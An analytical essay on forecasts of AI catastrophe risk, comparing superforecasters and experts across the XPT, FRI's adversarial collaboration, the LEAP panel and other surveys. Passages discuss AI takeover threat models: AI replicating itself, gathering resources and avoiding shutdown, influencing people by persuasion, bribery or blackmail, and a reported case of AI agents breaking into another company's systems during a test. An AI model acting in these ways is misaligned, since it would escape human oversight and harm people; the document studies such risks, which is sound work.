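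Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of questions, since someone could score well by being right about hydrogen and nuclear weapons while being badly wrong about AI. On the four AI outcomes, the experts were both more worried and more accurate. That slightly favours the experts, but the two groups differ in many other ways, and the comparison doesn't show that the more worried people within each group were better at forecasting AI.

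The AI Digest survey, whose questions were almost all about AI, found something similar. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that a naive reading would put AI on track for human-level machines in 2030, because the forecasters were about right on benchmarks and 2030 was their median date. The same reasoning would put AI on track for the later dates too, since the people who gave them did just as well.

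Epoch AI explains that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about what those scores mean. Lifland expected human-level AI in about 2031, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that it is decades away, largely because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it. A year of accurate benchmark forecasts can't show which of them is right.

Other XPT questions resolve in 2030, including some on employment and the size of the software industry that depend less on benchmarks. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, that will favour the experts by a factor of nine, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09.

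## Structured debates between the worried and the sceptical

Karger and colleagues found that four months of discussion in the XPT barely changed anyone's mind. The participants' short-run accuracy later gave no clear sign of which group to believe. In April and May 2023, FRI tried a smaller and more intensive format called an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree have to describe each other's views fairly and then agree on what evidence would change their minds.

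### The participants and their task

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how FRI chose 22 people with opposing views. The 11 "sceptics", nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all taken part in the XPT and had put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well, and FRI expected them to give a chance above 10%. Several had good public forecasting records. FRI began its search for the concerned group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

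Because FRI recruited people from opposite ends of opinion on AI risk, the gap between the two sides is much wider than the gap between experts and superforecasters in the XPT. The study can help explain why people disagree about AI risk, but it can't be used to estimate how far experts and superforecasters differ in general.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below one million or world output stays below $1 trillion a year.

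The project lasted eight weeks. The sceptics started by reading a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Both sides debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for questions that might change their minds. FRI's staff moderated about 35 of these calls and intervened on the forum when exchanges became hostile. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

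| Chance of existential catastrophe through AI by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Median before | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median after | 20% | 0.12% |
| Mean before | 28.4% | 0.54% |
| Mean after | 23.8% | 0.46% |
| Range after | 2.4% to 55% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The medians moved slightly closer together, but the sceptics' mean fell, so as a group they didn't become more worried. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously, or seemed likely to regulate it, after the release of GPT-4. Only one mentioned an argument about the danger itself, having reconsidered how often other species died out after humans arrived.

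These results come from the first of two studies. The second appears in the peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, which the journal *Risk Analysis* published in December 2025.

### Finding the cruxes

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, nearly all about events that could happen by 2030. Every two weeks FRI turned about 11 of the best into forecasting questions, and participants spent up to ten minutes on each. They spent about an hour on each of four questions, including one about economic growth by 2070. For every question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. FRI used those answers and each participant's overall risk estimate to calculate the risk if the event didn't happen.

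FRI ranked the questions by value of information, the measure from the conditional trees, and by value of discrimination, which measures how much an answer should narrow or widen the disagreement between two people. FRI calculated value of discrimination for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

The table gives each group's median answers for some of the questions.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Risk if yes / no, concerned | Risk if yes / no, sceptics |
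|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Median superforecaster puts extinction through AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
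| Superforecasters expect technology able to cause extinction by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| US law requires testing before AI systems are released | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Each side's most informative question about 2030 was whether people who currently agree with that side would change their minds. The question about alignment researchers scored 2.43% of the maximum for the median concerned participant and zero for the median sceptic. The question about superforecasters scored 1.15% for the sceptics and 0.43% for the concerned group. The question about economic growth by 2070 scored higher than either for the concerned group, at 8.93%, but only 0.02% for the sceptics.

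Among the other questions about 2030, the concerned group expected to learn most from those about war between major powers, the test of AI's ability to replicate, and a theoretical solution to alignment. The sceptics expected to learn more from those about lethal technology, AI interference in an election, and developers having to shut down a system that had sought power. Resolving one side's main uncertainty would therefore often do little to reduce the other's.

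Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. Six questions had no informational value for the median member of either group, including whether American economic growth would average 4% a year and whether AI would divide Democrats from Republicans. This may be partly because of how the questions were worded. Both sides thought it mattered whether AI systems tend to seek power whatever their goals, but a question about published examples of this scored zero. One participant said such examples would be easy to produce.

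Extra time could also reverse an answer. One question asked how the risk would change if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant said this would raise the risk to 37%. With an hour to think, the median was 17%, lower than the estimate if the events didn't happen. Individual answers in the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%, so this group had no shared view of how such events would affect the risk.

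### The self-replication question

The crux that most reduced disagreement between the two sides concerned tests by METR, then called ARC Evals. Participants forecast whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could do three things: devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation "in the wild". Counting both its short and long versions, this question reduced disagreement most in 49 of the 121 pairs, compared with only seven for the next best question.

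Rosenberg and colleagues work through the calculation for a typical pair, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael. Blake puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If the evaluators answered "yes", Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would hardly change, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they answered "no", Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points.

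Yael thinks a "yes" is 31.5% likely and Blake thinks it is 15% likely. Rosenberg and colleagues use a compromise of 22%, the geometric mean of the two odds converted back into a probability. On that basis, they expect the answer to close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points. Averaging the two possible gaps directly, weighted by their probabilities, gives a reduction of 1.0 point. The difference probably arises because Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

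Even this small narrowing depends on using the compromise probability of a "yes". With Yael's own probability, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because a consistent forecaster can't expect her estimate to rise or fall on average. With Blake's probability, the gap falls to 20.9 points. The pair should therefore expect to end up closer only if Yael has overestimated the chance of a "yes".

A "yes" may also be hard to interpret. Nearly all the sceptics would become more worried, but the concerned participants were divided. Some thought it would mean dangerous AI was coming sooner, while others would be reassured if evaluators had caught these abilities by 2030, because that would show that testing worked and might lead to regulation.

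On the forum LessWrong, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the study found parts of the wording confusing. The reader thought one of the criteria was much harder than the others for a leading model built to run on specialised hardware, and that meeting it would take a team of human engineers. If so, two forecasters could give very different probabilities for a "yes" only because they had imagined tests of different difficulty.

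The question runs until the end of 2030, and events up to late 2026 are relevant but don't settle it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI agents could get into another company's systems during a test, which should worry anyone who had given a "yes" only a 1% chance. But OpenAI contained those agents, and breaking into a system doesn't show that an agent can survive outside the developer's control. An alarming incident also isn't enough to settle the question, because an evaluator must reach a conclusion about all three abilities.

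### Did the two sides understand each other?

Many readers of the XPT results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk, or that the experts had spent too little time with thoughtful critics. The adversarial collaboration gave both sides far more time on a single subject, and they still disagreed. At the end, participants wrote the best arguments for each side. Most of the sceptics' points also appeared in the concerned group's summary of the sceptical case. Both groups included the arguments that extinction requires many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the arguments for the risk are mostly theoretical.

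The sceptics' summary of the concerned group's arguments matched that group's own list less well. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the summary left out the first argument on the list, that survival requires many things to go right. The omission matters because this argument concerns the structure of the whole problem. But the report supports it with only one participant's survey answer, so it may not have been the group's most common argument.

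Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied that the other side understood them, but some participants still felt misunderstood. Being able to list an opponent's arguments also doesn't prove that someone appreciates their strength, as Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge. They call the evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, partly because they chose sceptics who had all taken part in the XPT and given low estimates there. A study of such people can't show how someone would respond to a first serious encounter with the arguments.

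Adversarial collaborations on other subjects also often fail to produce agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who had taken part in them. When asked whether either side had changed its beliefs, about 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of those scholars had run studies together and so had new data to learn from, whereas the people debating AI mostly had each other's comments and the news.

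### Different expectations for 2030

The two groups mostly still disagree about the long run when they suppose that the same event has happened by 2030, so their disagreement does not come only from different expectations about 2030. The concerned group's initial median of 25% was 250 times the sceptics'. If the self-replication question resolved "yes", the ratio would fall to 25, but the gap in percentage points would hardly change.

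The groups' near-term forecasts often differed widely, as the 80% and 10% for a testing law show. On some questions they were close. For one about AI's ability to write code, the medians were 65% for the concerned and 70% for the sceptics. Different forecasts for 2030 are part of the disagreement, but most of it would remain however those questions resolved.

One near-term question can do only so much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%. FRI also didn't ask how participants would react if several events happened together. A sceptic might change their mind far more if AI could replicate itself, had killed people and wrote its own successors than if only one of these were true. But these events would tend to occur together, so adding up their separate effects wouldn't give the right answer.

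People may also be poor at predicting how events will change their estimates. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would make little difference, yet within those same two months a few of them lowered their estimates substantially because of the growing political attention to AI. One went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. The cruxes may therefore matter more than the participants expected.

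### Catastrophe after 2100

At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes that AI or its misuse might cause over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes first happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
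| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies a total risk of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. (The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to nearly 40%, but medians needn't be consistent with each other.)

In the breakdown by period, adding the milder outcomes while keeping the 2100 deadline reduces the ratio between the groups' estimates from about 170 to less than 5, but widens the gap from 20 to 27 percentage points. Extending the deadline to 3023 then narrows the gap to 10 points. So the sceptics expect serious harm from AI, but mostly after 2100 and in forms that humanity survives.

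The two groups' disagreement about timing is partly about what happens after AI becomes very capable. The median probability that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work by 2100 was 88% among the concerned and 90% among the sceptics. But the median year in which participants expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned and 2450 for the sceptics. Three sceptics said it would never happen.

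The sceptics expected this long delay because many important tasks might keep needing people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and because robots might lag behind software. They also thought societies might decide not to use the most powerful systems, or find them too expensive. The concerned group answered that an AI system could act in the world through computers or by persuading, bribing or blackmailing people. They also thought AI would speed up its own development once it matched human researchers.

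Timing explains only part of the disagreement. Among the ways extinction could happen by 2100, the groups disagreed most about AI intentionally causing it, with medians of 12% for the concerned and 0.02% for the sceptics. For people deliberately using AI to cause extinction, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%. A large part of the dispute is therefore about what goals AI systems would have.

Many concerned participants believed in instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources and avoiding being switched off. An AI system might then kill people because they were in the way, or as a side effect of using up what they need to live. The sceptics replied that killing everyone would serve only a small share of possible goals, and that deception and violence have drawbacks and risks for whoever uses them. They accepted that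 instrumental convergence was possible but wanted to see examples of it.

The two sides also disagreed about long-run economic growth. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Every sceptic's forecast was lower than every forecast from the concerned group. Participants were divided on what such growth would imply about the risk of catastrophe. Ten thought it would mean a higher risk, eight thought it would mean a lower one, and four saw no effect. Some took it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, while others thought people could get that much useful work only from AI systems they could control.

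### Takeovers that people survive

FRI's definition of existential catastrophe leaves out some futures that many people would consider disastrous. AI systems could permanently take control while leaving billions of people alive in a productive economy, and the main question would still resolve "no". One concerned participant lowered their estimate during the project because they had come to think this kind of takeover was more likely relative to extinction or collapse. The lower estimate doesn't mean they had become more optimistic about AI.

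FRI checked how much the definition mattered by also asking how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. The sceptics evidently thought mass death was more likely than extinction or permanent collapse, but the gap was still large. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the two groups disagree about more than whether a few people would survive.

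That conclusion is sound, but the check doesn't address the objection about takeovers, because the check also depends on the number of deaths. The question about when AI will replace humans as the main force in the world comes closer to addressing it, and the groups' answers were four centuries apart. That question is also an imperfect measure of catastrophe, because some participants thought such a future could be good.

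### Starting assumptions and the burden of proof

The last explanation is that the two sides had different views of how the world changes. The sceptics generally assumed that big changes take a long time and that reality rarely follows a theory. The concerned group reasoned from the arrival of humans, which was followed by the extinction of large mammals on most continents. Both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would end a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humanity would survive alongside something much more intelligent.

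The two groups also set up the calculation differently. A concerned participant, given the pseudonym Teshi, observed that sceptics multiply the probabilities of what must go wrong for humanity to die out. Teshi and others started from what must go right for it to survive, as Soares had recommended in his criticism of Carlsmith. Neither list is neutral, because each treats one outcome as the default.

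Rosenberg and colleagues compare whose change of mind each side would find informative, and see the answers as further evidence that the two sides have different worldviews. But the question about superforecasters described them becoming more worried, while the one about alignment researchers described them becoming less worried. A sceptic who is already at 0.1% has little room to go down, so the lack of any reaction to the researchers doesn't necessarily show distrust. A better test would have been to ask the sceptics how they would respond if those researchers doubled their estimates. One sceptic did say that the researchers' way of thinking was too different from his own for their change of mind to count for much.

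According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about what this meant. One suggested that it reflected the burden of proof and had little to do with temperament. Nobody has built a superintelligent AI system, and in this reader's view no existing technology could kill everyone. The reader argued that sceptics can point to that record, whereas anyone who predicts a break with it has to explain why the future will be different, which takes a longer argument.

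Another reader accepted this explanation but thought it did not make the arguments more reliable. In the reader's view, long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and this one had failed to persuade people chosen for their forecasting records. The reader would have thought differently if the superforecasters had moved up to even 1% or 2%. This is a serious objection to the concerned group's case, but it is weaker than it looks because FRI had selected sceptics whose estimates were already low and whose records came from short-run questions.

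The historical record doesn't settle who has the burden of proof either. Both groups thought AI more capable than humans was likely this century, and its arrival would have no direct precedent. "Humanity has always survived" and "less intelligent species often haven't" are therefore both extrapolations from cases unlike this one. Researchers would also need to know whether the concerned participants prefer theoretical arguments on other subjects before calling that preference a general worldview. If they do so only about AI, it could be special pleading, as one of the readers suggested. FRI has proposed testing this in debates on other topics, and checking whether people who trust such arguments forecast better or worse than those who don't.

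## Expert panels and surveys in 2025 and 2026

Neither the XPT nor FRI's debates had a representative group of AI specialists. In June 2025 FRI began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of a much broader set of experts. In the ninth survey, a year later, the experts' estimates of the risk of catastrophe were two to three times the superforecasters'. In the XPT, the experts' estimates had been about 6 to 35 times as high.

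### Who answers the surveys

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025) set out to recruit the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. They compiled lists of highly cited computer scientists, economists who study technology, people who had worked on leading AI models or at well-funded AI companies, and staff at policy institutes. They also invited people from *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, 12 of whom joined. Over the first three surveys, 339 experts took part, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public.

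The lists grew to 4,013 names, and 280 of those people, about 7%, completed a survey. The other 59 experts presumably joined by other routes, such as a colleague's recommendation. Response rates ranged from 3.5% for people in industry to 11% for policy specialists. Experts with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who answered, while staff of the leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered.

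Murphy and colleagues correct for this by raking, a standard method in opinion polling that gives some respondents more weight than others until the sample resembles the people invited. In the first wave, an expert with ties to effective altruism counted about a third as much as one without, and an employee of a leading AI company counted about twice as much as anyone else. The weights hardly changed the results, but the first three waves asked about AI's capabilities and adoption, and ties to effective altruism probably affect forecasts of catastrophe more. Weights also can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. For example, if policy researchers who were more interested in AI risk were also more likely to reply, the results would still lean towards their views.

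LEAP pays experts $2,000 a year, and superforecasters $1,000, if they complete every survey. It also awards prizes for accurate forecasts and good written explanations. Each survey has five or six questions. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90, or about 8 and 16 minutes per question. That is a long time for a survey, but far less than the 80 hours the median sceptic in FRI's debates spent on a single subject.

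As in the XPT, the accuracy prizes give panellists little reason to forecast catastrophe carefully, because most of those forecasts are for distant dates and the Brier score hardly penalises errors in probabilities close to zero.

The experts also disagreed more than the medians show. When LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, the median expert gave a 60% chance. A quarter of the experts said more than 81%, and another quarter said less than 30%. On questions where experts gave a range instead of a single number, Murphy and colleagues attributed about half of the total variation to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

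### The gap between experts and superforecasters

Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It used the XPT's threshold for a catastrophe and covered catastrophes that AI directly causes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' medians. The superforecasters' medians come from insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article. The table compares these medians with the XPT's.

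| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The experts still see more danger than the superforecasters, but their median for 2100 is now 2.1 times the superforecasters', down from 5.6 times. The gap for 2050 and 2100 narrowed mostly because the experts' estimates fell by more than half, while the superforecasters' rose only slightly.

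The superforecasters' median for 2030 rose tenfold, even though LEAP's forecasters had about half as much time left for a catastrophe to happen. The implied yearly risk is therefore about 18 times what it was in 2022. Part of the increase could be noise, since few people have a firm view on whether an unlikely event has a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 10,000 chance.

AI experts as a profession have probably not become so much less worried. In the previous wave, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found that both experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the preceding nine months. More likely, FRI asked different people. In the XPT, 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup. In LEAP's first wave, weighting reduced the share of experts with any tie to the movement to 12%. LEAP's experts also put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by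 2100 at 10%, half the XPT experts' figure and close to the XPT superforecasters' 9%. FRI could test this explanation by asking the XPT's experts the Wave 9 questions.

The remaining gap seems to come from different views about what very capable AI would do, or how well people would respond to it, rather than about how fast AI will advance. Murphy and colleagues found that experts and superforecasters mostly agreed about AI progress in the first three waves, though experts expected slightly more. In wave 9, participants also estimated the risk assuming rapid progress up to 2030. According to insider.gr, both groups' estimates roughly doubled under that assumption. The experts' median for 2100 rose from 5% to 10%, and a doubling would take the superforecasters' from 2.4% to about 5%. If the groups had disagreed mainly about speed, assuming the same speed should have brought their estimates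 together, but they still differ by a factor of two.

Superforecasters and specialists have been closer on narrower dangers. FRI, which published a study of biological risks from language models in July 2025, has found them relatively well aligned on such risks and on AI-assisted cyberattacks. These questions may be easier to agree on because they specify how the harm would happen, whereas someone forecasting an AI catastrophe of any kind first has to decide which routes to take seriously.

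### If progress is slow or rapid

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes two of the scenarios for 2030 that Wave 9 used. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the experts' median estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe:

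| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Risk increases roughly fivefold from the slow world to the rapid one for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelvefold for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute summarises this as roughly a fivefold increase.

The scenario formula can show how much weight these numbers place on rapid progress. If slow and rapid were the only two possibilities and *w* were the chance of the rapid one, the 2050 estimates would require

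2% = *w* × 5% + (1 − *w*) × 1%,

so *w* is 25%. The same calculation gives 24% for 2030, which looks reassuringly consistent. But for 2100 it gives 37.5%. The scenarios describe the state of AI in 2030, so their chances can't depend on whether the forecaster is thinking about deaths by 2050 or by 2100.

LEAP also includes a middle scenario, which can remove the contradiction. Suppose a forecaster gives slow progress a 30% chance, moderate progress 50% and rapid progress 20%. If she puts the risk under moderate progress at 0.15% by 2030, 1.4% by 2050 and 4.8% by 2100, her overall estimates match all three of the experts' medians. Her risk under moderate progress is nearly as low as under slow progress at first and becomes much higher later, which makes sense if moderate progress mainly delays the most powerful systems.

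Many other combinations fit equally well. She could give the rapid scenario zero probability and put the risk in the moderate world at 0.3%, 2% and 5%. As long as the moderate world is at least as dangerous as the slow one, the rapid scenario's probability can be anything from zero to 24%, so the two-scenario calculation gives an upper limit. That limit applies only to a single consistent forecaster, and a group's medians may not be consistent.

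To calculate AI's share of the total risk, the Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem by dividing each respondent's estimate for an AI catastrophe by that person's estimate for a catastrophe from any cause. The median expert attributed about 67% of the risk this century to AI if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow.

Those shares suggest that experts think rapid progress makes AI more dangerous without making anything else safer. In the rapid world, the medians by 2100 are 10% for AI and 15% for all causes, which leaves 5% for everything else. In the slow world, an AI risk of 2% that makes up 30% of the total also leaves about 5%. Very capable AI might be expected to reduce some other risks, for example by speeding up the development of vaccines, but there is little sign of this in the medians. (Subtracting medians is only approximate, and some panellists argued that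 AI will be so entangled with other dangers that nobody could separate them.)

None of this shows what would happen if governments slowed AI down, because a world in which AI advances rapidly by 2030 probably also has weaker regulation and fiercer competition. But both the optimists and the pessimists on the panel gave a causal reason, writing that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt.

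### A share mistaken for a probability

In LEAP's first wave, experts did not give probabilities for rapid or slow progress, although the first version of Murphy and colleagues' paper reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario by 2030 and a 28% chance of the slow one. The 23% is very close to the 24% and 25% calculated above, but the agreement is therefore little evidence for the weight on rapid progress.

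LEAP asked what percentage of its panellists would say, in 2030, that each scenario best matched the progress of the previous years. That percentage differs from the probability of the scenario unless everyone on the panel would recognise the right one. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to choose it even if it doesn't. She should then answer 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 10%, or 28%. If she answers 23% with the same expectations about the panel, she believes that rapid progress has a 16% chance.

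Her best answer also depends on how LEAP scores it. Under a squared penalty, she should give the average share she expects, 28%. Under a penalty equal to the size of the error, she should give the median of her distribution, which is 10% because she thinks progress will probably not be rapid. Few people will work this out during a survey, especially when the scenario descriptions run to more than three pages. At least one superforecaster later said he had answered as if LEAP had asked for a probability.

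Two readers on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed the problem, and one of them, who writes as titotal, published an analysis of it. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) then corrected the paper and, according to the comments under its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, corrected the announcement too. The revised text says the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. That describes the question accurately, but nobody can tell how many respondents understood it that way, so the figure is hard to use.

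FRI had good reason to word the question indirectly, because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. An organiser can't look up the right answer but can count panellists' votes. The method resembles reciprocal scoring and has the same weakness, since a forecaster's answer mixes her view of the world with her view of other forecasters. titotal suggested asking for both the plain probability and the prediction about the panel. Readers would learn what experts believe from the first, and FRI could score the second.

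The phrase "best matched" is also a problem, because the scenario closest to reality may still be far from it. Even a correctly worded probability would therefore not have been the chance that the rapid scenario happens as described. One of the readers also objected that the slow scenario was already ambitious, since it included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. If AI progress stalled well short of that, panellists would still have to call it "slow". The low risk that experts gave under slow progress in Wave 9 is therefore probably for a world in which AI keeps improving, and is weak evidence about the risk in one where it stops.

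Good Judgment, the company that supplies LEAP's superforecasters, has also complained about how FRI presented their answers. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects to FRI's description of them as "bullish" about when AI would beat them on a forecasting test, and argues that the full report is more nuanced than the blog post. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter. But in both cases the problem was in a short summary, which is what most readers of these surveys will see.

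### Smaller disasters

Wave 9 also covered AI-driven events that kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The superforecasters' median was the highest of the three, so they evidently do not give low probabilities to every kind of AI harm.

The superforecasters disagree with the experts about how far the harm is likely to spread. For 2050, the experts' estimate for this smaller event is 31 times their estimate for a catastrophe, while the superforecasters' ratio is 80. Good Judgment's superforecasters showed the same pattern when they reviewed Carlsmith's argument. In Wave 9, some panellists expected warning events to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

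Both groups thought that such an event, if it happens, has a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031 and an even chance of coming by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031 for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. Panellists most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, with military systems next. The death threshold is much easier to meet than the damage threshold, since a single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, while only the worst natural disasters cost $100 billion.

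The survey closed about a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the answers don't reflect that incident. Asking the panel the same questions again would show whether the incident changed anyone's estimate of a catastrophe or only their estimate of the smaller event.

The speed of AI progress affected the experts' forecasts of ordinary harm much less than their forecasts of catastrophe. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expected this to reach $46 billion in 2031 after slow progress and $70 billion after rapid progress. The rapid figure is about 1.5 times the slow one, whereas the forecast risk of catastrophe was at least five times higher with rapid progress. Anyone can soon check the cybercrime forecasts for 2026, which were $25 billion with slow progress and $31 billion with rapid progress.

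One of the questions was about the spread of authoritarian rule among the world's ten largest economies. Two of them, China and Russia, are currently classed as authoritarian in the Economist Intelligence Unit's index of democracy. The median expert gave about a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the other eight will also be classed as authoritarian by 2040. LEAP's main question about catastrophe doesn't count such a loss of democracy, which needn't kill anybody.

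### Surveys with other definitions

*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) AI Risk Initiative, describes a survey of 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts considered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to weapons. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), they gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. These estimates are much higher than that of LEAP's experts, who gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 a 0.3% chance.

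Most of this difference comes from how catastrophe is defined. The MIT study counted more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. LEAP's threshold is about 800 million deaths. The MIT study's financial threshold is low, roughly a thousandth of the world's yearly output. American cybercrime losses alone would pass it in five years at the 2025 rate, if losses can be added up over several years, although AI isn't responsible for all of them.

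LEAP's question about smaller disasters is a better comparison, because it has the same financial threshold and a much lower death threshold. LEAP's experts gave roughly a 16% chance of any such event by 2031. If the MIT experts' 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. But the risks overlap, since one cyberattack might count under several headings, so the total could be much lower. The list also includes inequality and environmental harm, which can cost $100 billion without any single event. Some of the difference may also come from asking about 24 dangers one at a time, which tends to raise people's estimates, as it did with the doctors who saw a longer list of diagnoses.

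IDM notes that many risk-management frameworks call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". Whether that label fits depends on the kind of catastrophe, because a $100 billion loss spread across the world economy is very different from a million deaths. The study is more useful for comparing the 24 risks with each other, because it defined catastrophe the same way for all of them. When the experts assumed cost-effective precautions, their estimates fell for every risk, but five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

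Surveys about human extinction also differ because many of them count futures in which people survive but lose control. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey of researchers on the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment. The median was 10%, with a quarter of the researchers at 1% or below and another quarter at 25% or above. That median is twice what LEAP's experts gave for a catastrophe by 2100, although killing everyone is much harder than killing a tenth of people. The difference could come from including disempowerment without mass death or from surveying different people.

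A February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and thinkers in the AI-safety and existential-risk communities shows how much estimates can depend on who is asked. Their median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%, and nobody gave less than 5%, which was the median for an AI catastrophe on LEAP's much broader panel. People who think the danger is negligible rarely work on preventing it, so a group like this will give high estimates whether or not they are correct.

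Hanania concludes that the field "can't agree on anything", which gives an outsider little guidance. One of his readers replied that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same effort to make the risk far smaller. That is reasonable for cheap precautions, but a government deciding whether to halt a profitable industry would want to know which number was closer to the truth. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments shouldn't rely on either number, because neither comes from a tested model or method. One of its authors advises LEAP and thinks the project is extremely valuable.

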